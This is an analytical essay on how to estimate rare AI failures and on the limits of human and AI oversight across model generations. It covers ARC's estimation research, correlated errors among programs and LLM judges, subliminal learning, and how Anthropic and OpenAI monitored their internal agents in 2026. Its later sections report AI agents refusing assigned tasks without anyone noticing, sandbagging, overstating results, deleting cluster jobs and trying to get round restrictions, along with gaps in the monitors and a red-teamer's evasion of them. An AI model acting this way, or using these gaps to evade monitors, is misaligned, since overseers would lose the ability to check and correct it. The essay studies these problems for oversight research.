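The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a rare failure from a model's internal structure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the basic problem as estimating how likely a model is to produce a certain output, given a precise description of its inputs, when that output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

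One study of small transformers estimated how often a given word or word fragment would be the model's top choice. One of its methods records the model's internal activity on a set of inputs, then splits each record into the part along a direction that matters for the target word and everything else. The method combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the word. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million combinations, so the method can detect events much rarer than one in 10,000. It works well only if the two parts vary independently.

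Parulekar and Liu tested this method and several others on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They got the true values by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source, where a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. Importance sampling that searched for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest words, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's combination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

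Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can consist of nine one-in-ten events in a row. Their method generates many artificial states of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than the combination method on two of the three models and about as good on the third.

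When underestimates counted much more heavily, the combination method did better because it tended to err on the high side. The staged method sometimes gave far too low a probability because it assumes the internal activity follows a simple statistical distribution, while the real distribution has different extremes. These estimates of unseen failures assume that an approximation fitted to ordinary inputs still holds far out in the tail.

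ARC's longer-term aim is to avoid such guesses by understanding the cause of the behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating it this way takes about 3 million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10^18. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

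ARC therefore wants a method that never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour in a sample. It looks for explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm can use even if no person can understand them. Its researchers conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling.

The latest published result, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), covers a much simpler case: a basic type of neural network with random, untrained weights. The researchers calculated how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's activity change from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through it. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, this method can match the accuracy of sampling in less time, with a speedup proportional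 to the network's width.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as events became rarer, whereas random checks become less useful.

That is still far from a trained language model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains that ARC still needs ways to identify the structure that training adds, to handle real inputs instead of mathematically simple ones, and to define good behaviour. On the first, the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

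If the plan worked, people would not have to check many outputs. They would mainly need to define what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee would be only as good as that definition. ARC suggests that a detector built from AI systems could apply the definition to the model's outputs, but acknowledges that a more capable model might fool the detector.

Each new generation would need a new explanation. ARC's researcher thinks someone has to build it during training, because a finished model's structure could in principle be so well hidden that no efficient analysis would find it. ARC hopes finding the explanation would take no more than about as much computing as the training itself. Each generation in the chain would then need roughly twice as much computing as training alone.

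### Trying to cause the failure

Adversarial search looks for inputs that make a model fail, and adversarial training uses those inputs to teach the model not to fail. In an early attempt at very high reliability, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), then at Redwood Research, trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter would miss, and the researchers retrained it on what they found. The average time to find a new example rose from 13 minutes to 26 for contractors with a search tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 for those without it. Contractors could therefore still beat the retrained filter in less than an hour on average.

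AI systems can now do much of the searching. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance. They also used their forecasts to choose between a cheap attacking model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast identified the more successful attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often overall. When one attacker was more than a hundred times as successful as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

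A failed search is hard to turn into a guarantee. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, the rule of three applies to hours of searching. After 100 hours without success, testers can be 95% confident that the same kind of search would take more than about 33 hours on average to find a failure. This bound doesn't cover a better attacker, or how often ordinary users would trigger the failure by chance. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

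Adversarial training also tends to make the remaining failures harder to detect. ARC describes a plan in which one process looks for inputs that cause catastrophes while another trains the model to avoid them. As training succeeds, catastrophes become rarer even on the worst inputs the search can find, so random sampling takes longer and longer to detect them. This is one of the problems ARC's estimates are meant to solve.

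Known attacks make a quick first test for each new generation. But if developers also used those attacks to train it, a clean result shows little more than that the training worked on those examples. The search has to start again with attacks the new model hasn't seen. Keeping the same overall confidence across a chain of 20 generations changes the rule of three to roughly a rule of six, so each generation would need about 200 hours of searching without finding a failure to support the claim that 100 hours supported for one. The attackers would also have to improve as fast as the models, or a search might find nothing only because the attackers had fallen behind.

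## Correlated failures: programs and models that err together

Testing can't show that one program fails less than once in a billion runs. But if two programs each fail once in 32,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only about once in a billion. About 96,000 clean runs of each program would be enough to support the 1-in-32,000 rate. N-version programming applies this idea by having separate teams write versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and says that cost was always a major obstacle, but that people have begun to experiment with multiple versions again now that language models write them cheaply. An AI laboratory relies on similar reasoning when several models or people check the same work.

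### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

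Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed on 704 of those inputs, when fewer than one would be expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Voting would still have helped a good deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed 702 times in the million tests, while a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement, assuming that two failing versions always outvote a sound one. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, a more than 600-fold improvement.

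About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of the shared ones were subtle. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which some programmers did by checking an angle. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of these cases. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson stress that their result applies to this one problem and doesn't show that N-version programming never works.

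### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never had any contact. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in a model from 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which measures how hard that input is. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a single version. Two independently written versions both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ²:

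joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though no programmer copied another. Knight and Leveson found some support for this when they gave the programmers a questionnaire and got surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

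The same formula applies to people or models that check work. Suppose every checker misses the same 1% of flawed items and catches the rest. Two checkers together still miss 1%, and so do 20, whereas two independent checkers with the same miss rate would together miss only 0.01%. An auditor who knows only each checker's miss rate can't tell these two cases apart. To do that, the auditor needs results from both checkers on the same set of known flaws.

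### A thousand checks that count as 20

Correlated errors also make a sample of items less informative. Suppose reviewers read ten complete agent sessions of 100 actions each. If an agent misunderstands its task at the start, most of its session may be flawed, so reviewers learn less from the second action than from the first.

Let n be the total number of items, m the number in each cluster (here, a session), and c the correlation between items in the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's average includes m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each c times as large. Adding them up shows that the sample is only as precise as an independent sample of size

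n / (1 + (m − 1)c).

This is the effective sample size, a standard tool in survey statistics. With n = 1,000, m = 100 and c = 0.5, it is 1,000/50.5, or about 20. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent checks that found no failures would support a failure rate below 0.3%, while 20 would support only a rate below about 15%.

Reading more of each session hardly helps. Ten actions from each of the ten sessions have an effective size of 18, so the other 900 checks add only two. Spreading the checks over more sessions helps far more:

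| How reviewers spend 1,000 checks | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions, 100 actions each | 168 | 48 | 20 |
| 100 sessions, 10 actions each | 690 | 357 | 182 |
| 500 sessions, 2 actions each | 952 | 833 | 667 |
| 1,000 sessions, 1 action each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A simple random sample avoids this problem only for claims about the pool it came from. If all the examples in a pool come from ten situations, even 10,000 random checks provide little evidence about an eleventh.

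### Later generations inherit what reviewers cannot see

Reviewers who miss a flaw in generation N of a long chain may catch it in generation N+1, but only if each check is a fresh chance to find it. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaw types half of the time and the other 10% never. Their average detection rate is 45%. If every check caught 45% of the remaining flaws, 0.25% (0.55^10) would survive ten checks. The actual share is about 10% (0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1).

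| Checks so far | Flaws that survive | Prediction from the 45% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.0006% |

The two columns are almost the same for the first two checks, so a laboratory that tried out its review process twice would probably not notice the problem.

Undetectable flaws accumulate when each generation adds new ones. Suppose each generation adds 100 flaws of this mix and inherits everything that earlier reviews missed. The detectable flaws level off at 90, because reviewers remove as many as each generation adds. The undetectable ones increase by ten per generation and reach 200 after 20 generations, when they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Reviewers still find 90 flaws in every generation, so the process could easily look under control. In the earlier drift model, *h* is zero for the undetectable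 flaws, so auditing more generations doesn't limit them.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Whether AI judges can make up for sparse human checks depends on how similar their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models that shared neither.

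Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models that all give the right answer would then be marked wrong. Such mistakes could also explain some of the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 models were marked wrong in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024). They seem unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Among 130 models, the overlap rose with capability, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains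 part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, though they scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version.

Similarity between models may also limit what a successor can learn. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones, as generation N might label training data for generation N+1. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that all these findings are correlations, and that testing for causation would require making a model less similar to the other without making it less capable.

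Correlated errors reduce the information that a panel of judges provides. When several judges score the same item, their verdicts form a cluster, so the effective-sample-size formula applies with judges in place of items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

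Many of these questions are ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some "errors" are defensible readings. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. If each of two such judges errs on 8% of items, independence predicts that both err on 0.64%. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

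0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%.

The second judge therefore gets right only about 40% of the items on which the first is wrong.

Treating all these votes as independent can also produce false findings. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs, with ten votes per pair, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In up to 28% of samples, a test that counted 1,000 separate votes found a significant preference, but a test that counted 100 pairs did not.

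### Traits that pass through filtered data

In the extreme case, no reader of the training data can find the flaw. In the owl experiment described earlier, a trait passed through filtered number sequences. That experiment builds on work by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term "subliminal learning" and found that a tendency to give harmful answers can pass from a teacher model to a student in the same way.

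Reviewers could read every one of these sequences and find nothing wrong, and an AI judge that looks for suspicious content would do no better. For this flaw, *d* is zero for both the reviewers and the judge.

The effect largely disappears unless teacher and student start from the same base model, or from very similar ones. In support of this, the researchers prove that a small training step on the teacher's output pulls a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher, whatever the data is about. A chain that repeatedly updates one base model is therefore more exposed than one in which each generation begins with new parameters. A laboratory could also have a model with a different base write the training data, which should block this route but not ordinary errors in the content of the data.

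### When ten reassuring papers share one assumption

People who decide whether to release generation N+1 have to combine many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they can do this incorrectly even if every piece is sound and no agent is scheming. In their example, generation N writes ten research papers that each provide some evidence that N+1 is not scheming, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how such agents behave.

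As a rough calculation, suppose people start with even odds that N+1 is scheming, and each of ten papers doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory they share is false, and that the papers would then look just as reassuring if N+1 were scheming. The probability falls only to about 17%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change that. If people instead examined the theory until their doubt fell from 20% to 2%, the probability would fall to about 2%. Scarce human time is therefore better used to check assumptions that many results share than to check a random sample of the results.

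Accounting for correlated failures requires knowing which assumptions the results share. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For instance, if N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that relied on the assumption that it couldn't would fail together. An agent could select a few key papers for people to read closely, but people would then rely on its judgment of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents distil a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, and mapping the dependencies in a diagram, as engineers do in some safety assessments. Debate protocols don't yet solve the problem, because they mostly combine their parts by simple logic rather than by weighing correlated probabilities.

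The errors in each paper may also be ones that human reviewers tend to miss. Besides the effect of training on approval, Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also invent the measures of alignment that later research tries to improve, and a hidden flaw in one measure would then affect all the work that uses it.

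Human science has shared errors too, and later work usually exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment research this correction may come too late, because the first clear sign of an error could be the release of a misaligned system. This seems right for very capable systems but less so for today's, whose misbehaviour, they say, is often easy to catch. Their claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research is plausible given the results on AI judges, but those results concern short verdicts, and the paper doesn't measure correlation between whole studies.

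### Which remedies lower the correlation

The mathematical case for spreading checks over many sessions, tasks or types of user is strong when reviewers know what the clusters are. To find out whether spreading checks is worthwhile, a laboratory can check two items from each of many clusters and estimate c, the correlation between flaws in the same cluster. If 2% of items are flawed overall, but an item is flawed 51% of the time when the other item from its cluster is, then c is (0.02 × 0.51 − 0.02²) / (0.02 × 0.98), or 0.5.

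With one check per situation, the rule of three still applies, and the average-case guarantee covers a random item from a random situation. But reviewers often have to read much of a session to understand one action, so checking two or three actions per session may be a better use of their time. The method also can't correct for a shared cause that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't raise the detection probability.

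**Judges of different origin.** Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had an error correlation only 0.05 higher than two from different families. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Changing only the random seed in training helps even less. Adding a second copy of one small judge, trained with a different seed, raised the effective number of judges by 0.11.

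Mixing strong and weak judges lowered the correlation much more, to 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but it raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Low correlation isn't valuable in itself, since a judge that guessed at random would have a correlation of zero.

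If people settle only the items on which two judges disagree, a weak judge exposes somewhat more errors but creates far more work. Suppose the first judge makes 80 errors in 1,000 items. With error rates and correlations close to those measured, different second judges give these results:

| Second judge | Disagreements for people to settle | First judge's errors among them | Errors that both judges make |
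|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 147 | 74 | 6 |
| Another frontier model (8% errors, correlation 0.56) | 65 | 32 | 48 |
| A small open model (34% errors, correlation 0.07) | 348 | 44 | 36 |

People who check only disagreements never see the cases in the last column, so they also need to check a random sample of the items on which the judges agree.

Better voting rules do little to make up for shared errors. Kohli tried several and found that the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem in law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single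 model's 90.5%.

Judges can also share mistakes when the measured correlation between their votes is low. Hossain and colleagues simulated cases in which a group of judges with the same bias outvoted the rest. When these cases made up 20% of the data, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as if the judges had become more independent, yet only 79% of the verdicts that reached a three-quarters majority were correct. They recommend checking for shared mistakes with a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their tests, before relying on a panel.

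**Varied human reviewers.** The evidence that people's errors are less correlated than models' is thin. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent people on the sentence task, while the nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent models. But the estimate for people comes from drawing random labels from the pooled answers of 100 people rather than tracking individuals, and the task needs no expertise. The estimate also doesn't show that choosing people with different backgrounds would help.

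Knight and Leveson's tables imply that two programs from different universities failed together about 11 times per million tests on average, and two from the same university about 15 times. If failures were independent, both figures would be about 0.4. Using different universities may have reduced joint failures by about a quarter, but two pairs of programs account for more than a third of the joint failures between universities, so the difference could easily be chance. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

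In an AI chain, whether reviewers' verdicts are used in training may matter more than how varied the reviewers are. A laboratory could keep a separate group of reviewers whose verdicts are never used in training. Training would then not select directly for flaws that this group misses, though it would still favour flaws that people in general miss. Comparing the separate and regular groups' findings on the same items would roughly indicate how far the two have diverged. This proposal has no experimental support, and the separate group would gradually lose its independence once developers changed the training in response to its findings.

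## What people review at AI laboratories in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI monitors to scan most of what their internal coding agents do, and people read a few dozen of the resulting cases each week. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, a June 2026 press article from Help Net Security, reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week and that a monitor covers around 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The article describes an analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which took both numbers from the companies' own publications. The Anthropic figure is correct but omits part of what its staff read, and the OpenAI figure measures AI monitoring rather than human review.

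### From thousands of flags to about 50 transcripts

The figure of thirty summaries comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both built on an earlier Claude model, scan the work of most internal users. One reads only the agent's output, including its written reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. A further stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags and passes about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week. The number was still about 50 in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

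Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a monitor that raised about 10,000 flags a week. An AI filter and an AI summariser processed the flags, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one transcript for every 500 flags.

The monitors themselves read very different shares of different kinds of traffic:

| Internal traffic at Anthropic, April 2026 | Share that a monitor reads |
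|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | all |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Actions in the most common agent tools, with their prompts | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use, with prompts | 0.2% |
| All traffic, with prompts | a further 0.02% |

A monitor that reads 25% of actions covers more than 25% of the activity, because it also sees what led up to each action it reads. In a session of ten actions, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of reading at least one. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment risk rating in August all occurred in the 0.2% category. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published later that month, says the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier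 agents.

Carlucci and colleagues report a delay of about 30 minutes before review at OpenAI and about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. According to IT Brief UK, these came from tens of millions of trajectories. If there were 20 million, about one in 20,000 led to such an escalation. The rate is about 46 escalations a week, close to Anthropic's 50 a week.

People read much more than this in ordinary code review. According to Anthropic's February report, people review all code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which hold most of the important code for model development and infrastructure but only some of the research code. The report does not include the amount of code reviewed.

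### If the thirty summaries were a random sample

If 30 random checks all came back clean, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 9.5% (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). Fifty clean checks would lower that limit to 5.8%. A year of 30 clean summaries a week would lower it to about 0.2%, but only if the agents behaved the same way all year. Anthropic's staff used at least three generations of models between February and August.

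The misbehaviour Anthropic is looking for is far rarer than this. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, the monitors found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. To support the first figure, people would have to check 30,000 random outputs and find no such attempts, which would take about 19 years at 30 checks a week. The same test of the second figure would take 1.5 million checks and about 960 years. Reading summaries shortens these times because each summary covers many outputs, but the reader can't see what the summariser left out.

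### What selection by a monitor changes

People at both companies mostly read cases that a monitor has picked out. How much a clean result shows therefore depends on what share of the harmful cases the monitor picks out.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for harmful biological content were off for outside contractors who give feedback on its models, and who had about 133 million exchanges in that time. Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed the contractors' messages and flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to test the safeguards, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

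If those 62 were a random sample, they would leave room for nearly 5% of all transcripts to be harmful. But suppose the model flags 90% of harmful transcripts, each independently of the others, and the final review makes no mistakes. Two harmful transcripts would then both escape with a probability of 0.1², or 1%, so 62 clean reviews rule out two or more in the entire collection. The limit depends on the share that the model would flag:

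| Share of harmful transcripts that the model flags | Number that 62 clean reviews rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 1% | 299 or more |
| 0% | no limit |

How reviewers choose cases can therefore make a small number of human checks far more informative than random sampling, or make them useless. It also matters whether the cases are independent, because if one way of phrasing a request gets past the model, a thousand requests phrased that way will too.

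Anthropic's weekly monitoring has more stages that can miss a harmful session. Suppose a monitor reads part of 95% of sessions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, a second stage passes 80% of those to a human reader, and the reader recognises 80% of them as harmful. Multiplying these four rates gives an effective check rate of 55%, and a week with no findings would rule out four or more harmful sessions. In traffic where the monitor reads 0.2% and a session has only one revealing exchange, the effective rate falls to 0.12%, and a week with no findings would rule out only about 2,600 or more harmful sessions.

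The 80% figure for the second stage has some support from a test in which Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. But with only five trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how that affects what they catch. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

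The first stage catches far more in some tests than in others. In the April report, the monitor that reads prompts caught every transcript in an artificial set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, and five of seven real transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. A staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview wouldn't find these weaknesses by itself, and has withheld the details so that future models don't learn them from training data.

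This secrecy is a weak point in a bootstrapping chain. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences would work less well if an earlier Claude model that knew the weaknesses hid instructions in a successor's training data, though it considers this very unlikely.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. It considers a model that attacks independently at each of many opportunities, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. At that rate, the chance of exactly one attack is about 37%, so the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice. But most of the remaining 63% is the chance of no attack, and if such a model attacks at all, it attacks exactly once 58% of the time. The argument is stronger for models that attack more often. If they average three attacks, only 16% of those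 that attack do so just once.

To learn what the monitors miss, people have to read transcripts that no monitor selected, just as they need random labels to correct an AI judge. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that don't rely on a model's scores. They did not find many important failures that the AI scorers had missed. If they read for 50 hours at ten minutes a transcript and chose a third at random, they would have read 100 random transcripts. Even if none of the 100 had contained such a failure, they would only have supported a failure rate below 3%.

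### What a human check is worth

Anthropic measured how often its monitors catch test attacks, but its February and April reports don't give a catch rate for the people who read the results. The company also says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model's behaviour.

The February report does give a reason to expect a low detection probability for quick approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually needs the user's permission before running a command that isn't on their approved list. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It suspects that users have become less careful because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without approving each one.

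*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this "approval fatigue" and cites similar findings from other settings. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both habits save time, but they make *d* close to zero when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a flaw.

Reading the agent's own explanation first may lower *d* further. The same paper cites research in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view. Carlucci and colleagues apply this to code review, where reviewers receive the agent's explanation with the code and may confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. That is plausible, but their analysis relies on public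 documents and doesn't measure the effect. A laboratory could measure it by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to read the explanation first and the other half to read it only after giving an initial verdict.

There are a few measured results for audits of whole models. Anthropic has trained models to be misaligned and then tested whether an audit finds the problem. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three harmful models and wrongly accused neither of the two harmless ones. Three detections in three trials show, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 37%. In another exercise, a brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four altered models, but it also found somewhat concerning behaviour in all four ordinary models used for comparison. A fully automated audit caught seven of ten.

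More recently, Anthropic's audit of one such model missed its harmful behaviour, which appeared only in situations the audit didn't cover. The monitors for internal use recognised the behaviour, which supports having both audits and monitors. But the company says that only one of its earlier major exercises involved extensive work by researchers to make the fault hard to find.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

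These exercises are a form of fault seeding, a technique that software engineers use to estimate how many bugs a review has missed. Before the review, someone plants K known flaws among the items. If reviewers find k of them, then d is about k/K. If they also find r real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, then

real flaws at the start ≈ r × K/k,

real flaws left ≈ r × (K/k − 1).

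Suppose a laboratory plants 50 flaws among 2,000 code changes that agents have written. Reviewers read all the changes and find 40 of the planted flaws and 24 real ones. The estimated detection probability is 80%, so there were about 30 real flaws and about 6 remain. The 95% interval for the detection probability is 67% to 89%, which would leave between 3 and 12 real flaws. This range widens further because chance also affects which real flaws the reviewers find.

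The larger uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Reviewers could notice 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, and the exercise would give the same result. The 24 real flaws they found would then have come from about 60, leaving 36 undiscovered instead of six.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones. People plant the kinds of flaw they can think of, which are also the kinds reviewers look for. Real flaws have already got past the agent's own tests, and perhaps past training that removed whatever reviewers tended to catch. Planting also makes flaws more common, and reviewers who meet one in every 25 items are likely to be more alert than those who see one a month. A laboratory can reduce this last problem by planting flaws at a low, steady rate in everyday work, which may also keep reviewers attentive.

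In tests of Anthropic's monitors, the same monitor caught every planted flaw in one set and almost none in another, so no single number describes its detection rate. It makes more sense to estimate *d* separately for each type of flaw, and to have people who know the system's weaknesses plant some of the flaws.

A second reviewer can provide a check without planted flaws. If one reviewer finds 24 real flaws, another finds 20, and 16 are on both lists, then the first found 80% of the flaws the second found, so the estimated total is again 24/0.8, or 30. This works only if the two reviewers miss flaws independently.

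Anthropic could extend its test of the second stage to the people who read transcripts at the end of the process. Adding five transcripts with planted flaws each week would increase their reading by 10%. After a year, the 260 results would be enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. Anthropic would have to keep the planted flaws out of its products and training data. It would also have to repeat the test for each new generation, as with the correction of an AI judge, and five results a week are too few to do that quickly.

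### Agents that do alignment research

Checking is harder when agents run research projects instead of changing code. Carlucci and colleagues describe a system at Anthropic, the automated weak-to-strong researcher, in which several agents work in parallel in separate sandboxes and share their code and findings. Weak-to-strong research studies how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, which is the basic problem of a bootstrapping chain. Sharing findings saves work but lets one agent's mistake reach all the others.

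According to a news item on Webull, the August risk report disclosed that Claude agents had refused to do parts of an assigned task, and that the people in charge noticed only when someone reviewed the work by hand three days later. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the case, blames the habit of watching progress scores, passing tests and model-written summaries instead of the work itself. These measures evidently did not depend on whether the agents had done the whole task. Reading more summaries would not have helped if they left out the refusals, but opening one of the agents' records might have been enough to reveal them.

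Anthropic estimates in its April report that its monitor catches most kinds of misaligned behaviour by coding agents. The estimate excludes strategic sandbagging, in which a model secretly performs below its ability, for example by deliberately doing poor research. The report also lists common mistakes that Mythos Preview makes without bad intentions, such as overstating results or making a safety method look less promising than it is. Anthropic relies on staff who know about these mistakes to check the work.

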